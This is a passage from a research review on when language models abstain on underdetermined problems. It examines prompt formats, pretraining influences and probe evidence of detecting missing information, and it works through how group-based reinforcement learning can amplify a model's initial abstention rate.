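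The same models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of 600 other problems from the two datasets for which "Unknown" was the correct label. Given this option, the models abstained far more often on undetermined conclusions than on determined ones, but an "Unknown" answer is still weak evidence that a particular conclusion is undetermined. At these rates, only about 55% of "Unknown" answers would be correct in a test with equal numbers of true, false and undetermined conclusions.

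Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose this word almost as often as "Unknown", with a difference of at most 6.2 percentage points for any model and dataset. In one response, a model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option is called.

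The prompts don't fully support this conclusion. Those with a third label also changed the instruction from deciding whether the hypothesis was "true or false" to deciding whether it was "true, false, or undetermined", even when the third label was a random word such as "Triangular". The prompt therefore listed three possible verdicts and three labels, two of which had an obvious match, so using "Triangular" for "undetermined" was a sensible way to complete the set. A test of the extra option alone would keep the instruction "true or false" and add "Triangular" only to the list of labels.

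This also complicates the comparison with multiple-choice exams. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth answer to science, medical and reasoning questions had little effect, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any of the four datasets. But the instruction in those prompts stayed the same and did not suggest that a question might have no answer. The exams also differ from the logic questions in subject and number of options, so any of these differences could explain the smaller effect.

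Other changes to the logic prompts mattered little. Replacing the answer words with the letters A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points, and moving "Unknown" within the list changed it by at most 4.1. Abstentions also tended to repeat: when the models answered the same questions three more times, they abstained all three times on 66.1% of the questions where they had abstained before.

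Ling and colleagues accessed the three commercial models through a partner company that runs them on its own computers, and they report that performance differs greatly from the public versions. The exact rates for these models may therefore not hold for the products with the same names.

*When Not to Answer* (Saadat, Sogir et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 models on 1,000 unanswerable maths problems from UMWP and their answerable originals. Each question came with four numbers and "I Don't Know/None of the above" as possible answers, and an instruction to choose the last option when information was missing. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o was right on 97.7% of all 2,000 questions. Since half were unanswerable, it must have chosen the last option on at least 95.4% of those. But a model that made up a missing price, calculated a total and didn't find it in the list would also choose this option, and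 would count as abstaining.

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy in the same study from 75.6% to 85.6%, but also led to more false abstentions. Saadat and colleagues multiply the false abstention rate by the model's stated confidence, which runs from 1 to 5. This score rose from 0.011 to 0.145, so the false abstention rate rose from at most 1.1% to at least 2.9%.

### Does the option hide an answer that the model has?

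Ling and colleagues argue that the models often have the right answer and withhold it when "Unknown" is available. To test this, they returned to the questions on which the models had abstained and made them choose "True" or "False". The models were right about 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share α of these questions and guesses on the rest, then

0.66 = α + (1 − α)/2

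which gives α = 0.32. On this estimate, the models knew the answer in about a third of the cases where they abstained.

However, besides removing an option, the follow-up prompt told the models to pay more attention and that the question could be reasoned out. If the answer must be "True" or "False", a partial proof is a good reason to choose "True", even if it wasn't enough to rule out "undetermined" before. Some of the 32% may come from this hint.

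Ling and colleagues give an example of how the "Unknown" option can cut reasoning short. The problem is full of nonsense predicates and asks whether Kendra is presidential. Without "Unknown" as an option, GPT-5.4-nano combined five facts into a complete proof. With it, the model found the last rule of that proof but no fact that directly stated the rule's condition, and stopped, although the condition followed from the other four facts. It abandoned the search too early, as in the problem about whether Bob is quiet, and the extra option let it give an answer at that point.

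Ling and colleagues interpret another example as the model changing a correct answer at the last moment. The premises imply that Jack is human and that he is "either a human or a phone", so the conclusion that he is an iPhone is false if "either … or" means he can't be both. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that Jack could be a human who isn't a phone, and answered "Uncertain". They count this reasoning as support for "False", but finding one situation in which the conclusion is false shows only that it doesn't follow from the premises. The model never established that Jack can't be a phone, so "Uncertain" was consistent with its incomplete reasoning.

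The statistical evidence for a last-moment change is also weak. A separate classifier found that the reasoning supported the correct label in 40.6% of the responses that abstained and the opposite label in 37.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models attributed 94.6% to 100% of these abstentions to insufficient information rather than difficulty, although every question had an answer. So a model's claim that information is missing isn't enough to show that it detected a gap.

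### Do base models respond to the option?

Ling and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, at four sizes (E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B and 31B). At the two smaller sizes, the tuned versions chose "Unknown" considerably more often than the base versions. As size increased, the rate rose in the base models and fell in the tuned ones, and the two rates were nearly equal at the two larger sizes.

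All the questions in this comparison had the answer "True" or "False", so these are false abstention rates. Ling and colleagues tested only the three commercial models on undetermined problems, so the Gemma results can't show whether a base model chooses "Unknown" more often when that is the correct answer. A low rate in a small base model could mean that the model judged the questions well or that it rarely chose "Unknown" for any question.

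A low rate could also mean that the model failed to follow the format. The rate is the share of all questions on which the model's final answer is "Unknown", so a response that never gives a final answer counts as not abstaining. Larger base models probably follow a format more reliably, which could explain some of the rise in the rate with model size.

The comparison changed the prompt as well as the model. The base models received plain text that ended in "Reasoning:", while the tuned models received the same text in a chat template. The gap at the smaller sizes could come from the tuning, the template or both. Ling and colleagues attribute the effect to instruction tuning and report that, at these sizes, each percentage point of accuracy gained on FLD came with about 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra false abstention. Tuning may well increase the effect in small models, but it can't be the only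 cause, since base models also answered "Unknown", more often as they grew.

A second experiment applied the logit lens to three versions of Olmo-3-7B: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and one made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally computes next-token probabilities only from the last one. The logit lens applies that final step to earlier layers to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there.

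Ling and colleagues asked for a one-word answer and calculated

log P(UNKNOWN) − log [P(PROVED) + P(DISPROVED)]

at every layer, with and without UNKNOWN among the permitted answers. At the last layer, adding it raised this quantity by 11.7 in the fine-tuned version, 5.4 in the base model and 0.6 in the version with reinforcement learning. If these are natural logarithms, the probability of UNKNOWN relative to the other two labels became about 120,000 times higher in the first case, 220 times higher in the second and 1.8 times higher in the third. Most of the rise came in the last 8 of the 33 layers.

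These numbers show that the base model is more likely to answer UNKNOWN when the prompt offers that option, but they don't give its abstention rate. Suppose that without the option the model gives UNKNOWN one millionth of the probability of the other two labels combined. Multiplying that ratio by 220 raises it to only about 1 in 4,500. If the ratio starts at 1 in 100, the same increase makes UNKNOWN more than twice as likely as the other two labels together.

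The differences between the versions are also hard to interpret. The prompt with the option also explained when to choose it, and only the two trained versions received a chat template. The experiment used 800 items per version, which matches the total of the 500 answerable and 300 undetermined FLD problems used elsewhere in the paper. If these are the same problems, the averages mix correct and false abstention. The version with reinforcement learning may normally reason before it answers, in which case the probability of an immediate one-word reply could be a poor guide to its final answer.

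Moon found a similar lack of response in OLMo 3's RL-Zero General, which also comes from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. On 200 factual questions, the model abstained 18% of the time with no rule and 20% with the rule that rewarded abstention below 75% confidence. The instruction-tuned model's rate rose from 14% to 70% on the same questions. The two studies used different tasks and measurements, so their agreement is some evidence that this model responds weakly to invitations. It isn't evidence about the base model, which responded clearly in the logit-lens experiment.

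The measured rate also depends on the scoring method. The 20% comes from a language-model judge, while a rule that checked the first sentence for an abstention phrase gave only 1%. Moon did not resolve the difference.

### Chat templates before fine-tuning

A chat template causes a different problem when a model has never had instruction tuning. Moon tested a mid-training checkpoint of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, taken before supervised fine-tuning. With the scoring rule, a judge counted 72% or 73% of its responses as abstentions. Truncation may explain why the rate was so high for a model at this stage, since 99% of the responses under the 75% rule reached the 256-token limit and many never gave an answer.

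In the control condition, the prompt told the checkpoint never to abstain, but the judge found an attempted answer in only 29% of the responses, so about 71% would have counted as abstentions. When the prompt explicitly permitted "I don't know", the abstention rate was 67%. Because the rate stayed near 70% whether the prompt forbade, permitted or rewarded abstention, it doesn't measure willingness to abstain. After supervised fine-tuning, the model attempted an answer 96% of the time when told never to abstain, and abstained 38% of the time when allowed to.

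Any study of base models could easily add a test in which the prompt forbids abstention. If the abstention rate barely falls, most of the outputs counted as abstentions are probably unfinished or irrelevant text.

Reinforcement learning from a base model samples rollouts with a particular template, so the choice of template matters. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models solved far more maths problems without a template than with one, so the first rollouts of a run can look much worse than the model's performance on plain text. Their results concern correct answers, not abstention. A template might raise the abstention rate by making the model write like an assistant that admits to missing information, or lower it by making the model write like a tutor who always reaches a solution. It might also produce more text that never answers the problem.

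None of the published results covered here compare how often the same base model abstains on the same underdetermined problems with and without a template. Someone planning a training run should therefore measure the starting rate with that run's exact template, because the plain "Q: … A:" form gives the same model a different starting distribution of responses.

### Worked examples

Worked examples are a natural way to prompt a base model, because they show the expected format without relying on its ability to follow instructions. The model also learns from them how often to abstain. Suppose a prompt contains eight solved problems, four of which end in "cannot be determined". A model could copy that proportion and abstain on half of all new problems, whether or not any information is missing. Its abstention rate and false abstention rate would both be 50%, and its F1 score would be 0.5.

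The original UMWP study used this mix of examples with base LLaMA models, but we can't tell from its F1 scores whether the examples helped the models recognise missing information. The examples could also raise the score by making the models abstain more often overall, or by getting them to use the standard phrases that the scoring rule matches.

A greater overall tendency to abstain may also explain PaLM's lean towards "unknown" on ProofWriter. One could test how far the prompt's examples caused this by keeping their number fixed and changing how many have the answer "unknown". If raising that share from one in eight to four in eight increases abstention equally on answerable and underdetermined problems, the extra abstention is not a response to missing information.

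Examples don't always add much when the prompt already invites the model in other ways to say it can't answer. In Saadat and colleagues' tests, two solved examples lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 97.7% to 94.4% and left GPT-4's almost unchanged. The basic prompt already listed "I Don't Know" as an option and explained when to choose it, so the examples added little. These were assistant models, and a base model might depend on examples much more.

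### Which formats can show spontaneous abstention

A result can be evidence that a model abstains spontaneously only if the prompt was bare text, a plain question-and-answer form, or a chat template that doesn't mention abstention. Among the base-model studies, the results from the direct prompt in the UMWP study and from Kirichenko and colleagues' open-ended maths questions qualify. Shi and colleagues' refusal rates do not, nor do the logic results that depended on a listed label or worked examples.

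The question-and-answer form is probably the best default for a base model. With bare text, too many continuations never address the problem, and a template may be unfamiliar to the model. But "A:" still suggests that an answer exists, so a low rate in this form doesn't prove that the model would rarely say a problem can't be answered in other text. In Moon's tests, a request for brevity that didn't mention abstention reduced it by more than half, so it makes sense to try several neutral wordings and report the range.

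Invited formats are still useful for other questions. If a training run's prompt permits "I don't know", the rate under that prompt determines how many abstentions the run can reward. Invited formats can also help to detect whether missing information makes a difference, provided that researchers run them on matched answerable problems. Suppose a base model has these rates on Lena's problem and others like it:

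| Prompt | Abstention, underdetermined | Abstention, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question and answer | 2% | 1% |
| With permission to say "I don't know" | 30% | 25% |

Telling a model that it may say a problem cannot be answered raises abstention by 28 percentage points on the underdetermined problems and by 24 on the answerable ones, so only 4 of the 28 points depend on the missing information. Without that permission, the abstention rate is 2%.

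## Why do base models abstain at all, and can they detect missing information without saying so?

Because a base model learns only to predict text, its abstention rate depends first on how often similar training text says that a problem cannot be answered. It is harder to find out whether a model that makes up an answer has still detected that information is missing. If it has, its internal activity should differ between a problem that leaves out a necessary price and the same problem with the price included. Researchers have found such differences in instruction-tuned and reasoning models. For base models, the closest evidence concerns the names of athletes and films, not maths or logic.

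### What pretraining does to the abstention rate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of training text. Each question c has one correct answer, which the text gives with probability α_c. Otherwise the text reads "I don't know". If 95 of 100 pages answer a question and 5 read "I don't know", a base model that reproduced these frequencies perfectly would abstain on that question 5% of the time.

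Their argument about calibration explains why real base models should come close to such a match on average. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. Take any set of texts A, multiply the model's probability for each of them by s, and rescale everything so that the total is one. At s = 1, the loss changes at the rate

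p̂(A) − p(A)

where p(A) is the share of A in the training distribution. If the model gives A too little probability, raising it lowers the loss, so training should continue in that direction until the two match. Kalai and colleagues apply this to texts whose probability exceeds a threshold. The same calculation works for exercises followed by an abstention, provided that the model can adjust the probability of that kind of text.

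Suppose 2 in 100 exercises end in "cannot be determined" and the model gives this ending a probability of 0.5%. Raising the probability to 2% lowers the relevant part of the loss from about 0.111 to 0.098 per exercise. The gain is small, but it recurs with every exercise in the corpus.

The model could match the average rate of abstention in its training text by assigning "cannot be determined" a 2% probability after every exercise, whether or not information is missing. Its loss is lower if it concentrates that probability on the exercises where the text abstains, so pretraining favours detecting missing information when that is why the text abstains.

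Real text probably breaks this connection quite often. Many textbook problems refer to a diagram or a table, which can disappear when software converts the page to plain text. The solution remains, so the model is trained on a problem with a missing length followed by a calculation that uses it. To predict such pages well, the model has to invent plausible lengths. Without a count of these pages, it is unclear how much they contribute to confabulation.

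The best-known result of Kalai and colleagues is about errors on rare facts. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a base model to make up at least 20% of birthdays, even when the data contains no mistakes. The missing price in an invented word problem is not a rare fact that the model failed to learn, so this result doesn't explain why a model would make one up. In their idealised, error-free text, only "I don't know" could follow an underdetermined problem, so a model that reproduced the text perfectly would always abstain. Making up answers to such problems fits better with other causes they discuss, such as errors in the training text and prompts that differ from anything in it.

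Calibration also doesn't prevent guessing. A well-calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday can spread its probability over 365 dates and still produce a date every time. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that models of up to 52 billion parameters that had only been pretrained were well calibrated, as long as the prompt listed lettered answers. When they replaced the last answer with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and including 20 examples in the prompt didn't help.

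They point out that a model can choose well among concrete answers just by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it must judge each one independently. PaLM 2's avoidance of "nothing follows" fits this explanation, although rejecting a list of answers isn't the same as finding that a problem is underdetermined.

### How common is text that abstains?

Nearly all textbook exercises have answers, but some standardised tests include questions that may not. Quantitative comparison questions in the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools, always include the option that the relationship cannot be determined from the information given. Data sufficiency questions in the GMAT, a similar test for business schools, ask whether certain statements are enough to answer a question. Training on pages with such questions should make a model more likely to abstain after a list of options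 than after a plain word problem. This may contribute to the difference between invited and spontaneous abstention, although nobody can confirm it from the prompts alone.

Researchers can search open training corpora for such phrases. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on what models write about themselves, used a searchable index of two corpora, the Pile (383 billion tokens) and Dolma v1.7 (2.6 trillion). A similar search for "cannot be determined" would be easy, but the raw count would include unrelated uses, such as those in coroners' reports and articles about archaeology. Predicting a base model's abstention rate requires knowing how often an abstention follows an underdetermined problem, so researchers would also have to find the underdetermined problems that the text answers anyway.

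Dolma v1.7 also only approximates the training data of OLMo 2, the model family the paper studies, so even a careful count in Dolma would not give the exact rate in OLMo 2's data.

Searching for refusal phrases can greatly overstate how often responses abstain. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) examined four training corpora of 51,760 responses each and found 324 responses that opened with a refusal phrase, but only 57 of them actually refused to answer. Of the other 267, about half hedged and then answered, and many of the rest were dialogue or role-play instructions. Actual refusals made up at most about 0.06% of any corpus. These corpora were used to train small models on larger models' responses, so the figure doesn't describe web text, but it does show that a training set of tens of thousands of responses can contain almost no abstention.

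Benchmark scoring gives developers little reason to add more examples of abstention to the pretraining data. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who picks the pretraining mixture that scores highest on such tests gains nothing from these examples unless they also improve the model's answers.

### Assistant text in the pretraining data

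Recent base models have learned from more than web pages and books. Qwen2's pretraining data included multi-task instruction data and some text written by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe content. Web pages now also contain conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants. If a company tunes an assistant to admit that information is missing, and the assistant's responses enter a later pretraining corpus, a base model trained on that corpus can learn to abstain. Instruction data in which every request gets a full answer would make abstaining less likely.

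A base model's abstention rate may therefore partly reflect the tuning of earlier models. Base models from before ChatGPT are mostly free of this influence, and tests with harmful requests suggest that they refuse too. On 100 harmful instructions, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, refused about half. Its refusals were typically short and blunt, and some included claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

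The prompt had a large effect here as well. In an informal check, Pythia 12B, a base model with a public training corpus, refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt used a plain user-and-assistant layout. It refused all of them when the prompt also began by describing a helpful and polite assistant.

One likely explanation is that "Sorry, I can't help with that" and similar sentences are common online. If so, base models could also learn "I don't know" and "there isn't enough information" without any assistant transcripts. But a request for help with a crime usually contains words that signal the topic, while a problem with a missing price contains no word that signals the omission. Base models may also be just as likely to claim inability after an answerable problem. These results make spontaneous abstention in base models more plausible, but they don't show that missing information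 triggers it.

### Evidence of detection in tuned models

To test whether a model detects missing information, researchers examine its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They record the hidden states for many answerable and unanswerable questions, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. A common measure of the probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unanswerable question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

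*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reported early evidence that hidden states encode whether a question is answerable, even when the model makes up an answer. The first generated token was often a strong indicator, so some of this information was present before the model had written its answer.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested five reasoning models on maths problems. The researchers trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems from SUM, using hidden activations from 1,000 random points in the reasoning on each problem. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over the reasoning so far. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on and ended above 80% for most models.

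A mundane explanation for the rise is that these models often write remarks such as "maybe the problem lacks sufficient information" while they reason, and a probe that reads later tokens can pick up traces of those remarks. The models would then be detecting missing information, but not without saying so.

The researchers also interrupted failed responses and prompted the models to answer immediately. When a model had run out of tokens without reaching a conclusion, this could produce a correct abstention in more than half of cases. The models also often gave a correct explanation when asked why the problem was unanswerable. But that question reveals that there is a flaw, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the model had noticed it earlier.

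Gu and colleagues looked for detection in the written reasoning, with a language model as the judge, on questions that ranged from maths to medicine. In a manual check of 200 responses that abstained, all had mentioned the missing condition. If this holds generally, their rates divide the responses to questions with insufficient information as follows:

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
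|---|---|---|
| Noticed the gap and abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Noticed the gap but didn't abstain | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| No written sign of noticing | 54.7% | 47.1% |

Telling the models to first check for missing information raised abstention to 52.7% and 65.8%. Detection rose much less, to 56.5% and 72.8%, so the instruction mostly changed what these models did after they detected a gap. The bottom row is harder to interpret because a model may detect missing information without writing about it. A base model that writes a one-line answer gives no reasoning to judge, so only its hidden states or probabilities can provide evidence.

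### Does the probe detect the gap or the wording?

Unanswerable questions often differ from answerable ones in topic and vocabulary, and a probe can learn these differences instead of detecting whether the model recognizes missing information. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on SelfAware, the set of factual questions that Shi and colleagues also used. For five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, probes on the last token of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. A classifier that used only the words of the questions, without any language model, reached 0.87. Wagner concludes that most of the signal on this benchmark was available from the wording.

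A second test used questions from Reddit users, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. Sound and flawed questions came from the same forum, and the classifier that used only words fell to 0.59, while the probes reached 0.69 to 0.73. The probes' lead of at least 0.10 is better evidence of detection than the near-perfect scores on SelfAware, though a false assumption isn't the same as a missing premise.

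A probe might also be detecting questions that the model will get wrong. To test this, Wagner trained new probes only on unanswerable questions and questions the model had answered correctly. These probes still grouped the answerable questions the model got wrong with the other answerable questions, so they were not simply measuring difficulty.

The models' confidence in their answers was much less informative. Even a trained classifier based on this confidence separated answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. This matters for base models because checking how much probability a model gives its answer would be a way to detect missing information without a probe. Wagner scored one answer per question, so a wide spread across many sampled answers might still be a useful sign of missing information. Testing this would require a comparison with hard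 but answerable problems, which can also produce a wide spread.

The Reddit questions provide the clearest evidence that a model's hidden states can contain information about a false assumption that its responses make little use of. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B never explicitly contested a false assumption. When instructed to point out false assumptions, it contested 74% of them but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. Wagner then used the probe to choose which questions would get the instruction. With the probe set to select 35% of the questions, the model contested 42% of the false assumptions and objected to 14% of the sound questions.

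*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) studies a task closer to ours, in which a passage may lack the answer to a question. For each of two instruction-tuned models, the paper takes the average hidden state over unanswerable examples and subtracts the average over answerable ones. This gives a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new question's position along it is its score. When moved to datasets not used in training, a standard probe caught 30.2% fewer unanswerable questions, while the direction caught 7.4% fewer. A signal that depended only on one dataset's wording would probably not transfer so well.

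Lavi and colleagues also added the direction to the models' hidden states, which made the models abstain in 96% of cases. Removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage was insufficient. But the researchers had prompted the models to reply "unanswerable" when they couldn't answer, and chose the direction that most increased the probability of that word's first token. The direction could therefore represent the decision to write "unanswerable" more than the absence of information. The interventions show that the direction affects abstention, but not what normally activates it.

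*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the differences in wording by using templates in which only one slot changes. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it finds directions that control abstention for unclear questions, gaps in the model's knowledge and conflicts with human values. The directions for these three cases overlap only partly, so a direction found with obscure facts or harmful requests may not detect underdetermined problems. The templates also don't remove every surface cue, because a probe can still learn which words fill the slot in each group.

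Another weakness of SUM is that its originals are public competition problems that a model may have seen many times, while the edited versions are new. A probe could separate the two by familiarity alone, without detecting that a condition is missing.

### What researchers have found in base models

Base models have internal features that track whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the base versions of Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. They called a person, film, city or song "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The leading "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the invented film "20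 Angry Men".

The same features affected the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and blocking it greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat tuning reused a mechanism from pretraining. If so, a base model could have information about whether it knows a name before chat tuning connects that information to refusal.

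They also caution that recognising names doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge. A model can check whether it recognises a name at the end of the name, but to notice a missing price, it has to work out which quantities the question depends on and find that one never appears.

Kadavath and colleagues come somewhat closer to testing whether models detect missing information in maths. They trained models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". To get the training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted the correct ones. The largest model's predictions separated the trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864, but this fell to 0.624 on the maths problems in GSM8K. The predicted probability rose when the prompt included hints towards the solution of a maths problem,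 so it depended to some extent on the information available.

However, this training changed the whole model, not just a small probe on top of it. The result shows what a pretrained model can learn to predict, and is weaker evidence of what it detects without further training. Kadavath and colleagues did find that models without such training could judge whether their own sampled answers were correct, especially with examples in the prompt. But none of these tests removed a condition from a maths problem. The layer-by-layer results for Olmo-3's base model don't show whether it detects missing information either, because they measure its response to an extra label.

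### A test with balanced wording

An experiment on a base model could avoid most of these problems with invented exercises in which the same sentences appear in both groups. Suppose each exercise begins: "Lena buys 4 notebooks and a pen for 11 euros. Omar buys 4 rulers and a cup for 15 euros." It then gives one more price and asks one question:

| Added price | How much does the pen cost? | How much does the cup cost? |
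|---|---|---|
| A notebook costs 2 euros. | 3 euros | Underdetermined |
| A ruler costs 2 euros. | Underdetermined | 7 euros |

Each word appears equally often in the answerable and underdetermined versions, so a classifier that adds up a score for each word can't do better than chance, and neither version is more familiar than the other. The objects should be assigned at random in each exercise, or a probe could learn that pens tend to go with notebooks.

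The researchers should read the hidden state at the end of the plain "Q: … A:" prompt, before the model writes anything, and reserve some objects and sentence patterns for the final test. They should also test the probe on another kind of problem, such as the rule-based pairs in which adding "Bob is young" completes a proof. If the probe succeeds there, a shortcut specific to shopping exercises would be a hard explanation to defend.

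They should then sample answers to the same exercises. If the probe separates the two groups but the model abstains on 1% of both, the hidden states contain information about what's missing that doesn't visibly affect abstention. Shifting the hidden states along the probe's direction would test whether the model can use that information to abstain. A failed probe would be less conclusive, because the information might be present at another token or in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

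## How high must the base rate be for reinforcement learning to amplify it?

Reinforcement learning cannot amplify abstention in a model that always makes up a missing price, even if the model's hidden states encode that the price is missing. The abstention rate needed for training to work depends on the run. With eight rollouts per problem, a model that abstains 10% of the time produces an abstention to reinforce on most underdetermined problems, while a model that abstains 0.1% of the time does so on fewer than one in a hundred. A long run may still collect enough of those rare abstentions, unless training on answerable problems in the same run makes the model stop abstaining.

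### The chance that a group contains an abstention

Many training runs sample a group of G rollouts for each problem. Let p be the model's chance of abstaining on one particular problem. Each rollout then fails to abstain with probability 1 − p. Since the software samples the rollouts independently, all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and the chance that the group contains at least one abstention is

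1 − (1 − p)^G

| Abstention rate p | G = 5 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

When abstention is rare, the chance that a group of G responses contains at least one abstention is close to G × p, where p is the chance that a single response abstains. Doubling the group size therefore roughly doubles the chance. For half of all groups of eight to contain an abstention, p has to be about 8.3%.

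The relevant p is the rate of abstentions that earn the reward, under the run's own prompt and sampling settings.

### Why a group with equal rewards teaches nothing

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for RLVR, compares the rollouts for one problem with each other. It gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is the rollout's reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

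Suppose one of eight rollouts abstains and gets a reward of 1, while the other seven make up answers and get 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Training therefore strongly reinforces the abstention, which has an advantage of 2.65, compared with −0.38 for each made-up answer.

If no rollout abstains, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* calls this a zero-advantage group and shows that the reward-dependent part of the update vanishes. The same happens if all eight rollouts abstain. Many runs also penalise the model for drifting from its starting checkpoint, and that penalty still applies, but it carries no information about which response was better.

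Amplification also takes longer when the starting rate is low. As an idealised case, suppose that a single number controls how readily the model abstains. While the abstention rate p is small, the average update to that number is proportional to p, so 1/p falls by about the same amount at each step. Going from 1% to 10% reduces 1/p from 100 to 10, a drop of 90. Going from 0.1% to 10% requires a drop of 990, which takes about eleven times as many steps, and the rate barely moves for most of them. A run that ends too early can therefore look like a failure even though the rate was about to rise.

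### Two models that both average 10%

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so the average abstention rate over a dataset isn't enough to predict what training will do. For example, two models could both have a 10% abstention rate on underdetermined problems. A "uniform" model would abstain on each problem 10% of the time, while an "all-or-nothing" model would always abstain on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest.

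With groups of eight, about 57% of the uniform model's groups contain both an abstention and an answer, so GRPO can compare their rewards. The all-or-nothing model produces eight abstentions or none, so the rewards within each group are equal and GRPO gets no signal about abstention. Updates from other problems could still change the model's behaviour.

Real models fall between these extremes. If a model abstains 20% of the time on half of the problems and never on the other half, 42% of its groups contain an abstention, compared with 57% for a model that abstains 10% of the time on every problem. For a given average abstention rate, the share of groups with an abstention is lower when the rate varies across problems.

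Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, needs only one rollout per problem because it trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward. The advantage is roughly the actual reward minus this prediction. Suppose the critic at first predicts 0.1 for every underdetermined problem. The advantage is then +0.9 when the all-or-nothing model abstains and −0.1 when it makes up an answer. This provides a training signal that GRPO would not, although the signal fades as the critic learns which problems the model abstains on.

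PPO still needs the model to abstain at least once during training, because otherwise the critic learns to predict a reward of 0 for every underdetermined problem and no update favours abstaining.

### An experiment with different shares of unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues ran the best available test, because two of their four starting checkpoints were base models. They replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and trained each checkpoint on each mixture. Every prompt invited the model to abstain.

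The runs used PPO with one rollout per problem, so the group formula doesn't apply. The total number of abstentions in a run matters instead. Each run had 200 steps of 1,024 responses, for a total of 204,800, or about five passes through the training set. With 10% of problems unanswerable, roughly 20,500 of those responses were to problems where abstaining earned a reward. A model whose abstention rate on these problems stayed at 1% would produce about 205 rewarded abstentions, and one that stayed at 0.1% would produce only about 20.

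The table shows refusal rates after training, averaged over the three unanswerable test sets. The last column shows the rate on the SUM test set for the 10% mixture.

| Starting checkpoint | 0% or 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% | SUM test, 10% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | below 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | about 0.15 | about 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
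| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.1 to 0.2 | over 0.8 | over 0.8 | over 0.8 | 0.90 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also learned with the 10% mixture and reached 0.75 on the SUM test. The instruction-tuned models often reached their final level within the first 50 steps, while the base version of Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150.

A base model with a modest starting rate can learn to refuse most unanswerable problems without any supervised examples. But when only 1% of the training problems were unanswerable, the same model, starting from the same rate, kept a refusal rate below 0.2. Whether a starting rate is high enough therefore depends on the share of unanswerable problems in the training mixture.

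With the 30% mixture, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on answerable test problems was about 0.49, close to its best in any run, so it had not learned to refuse everything. At 50%, its accuracy fell to 0.43. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from about 0.55 with no unanswerable problems to 0.45 with 50%, so the largest share increased refusals only slightly while noticeably reducing accuracy.

### Do the starting rates explain the difference?

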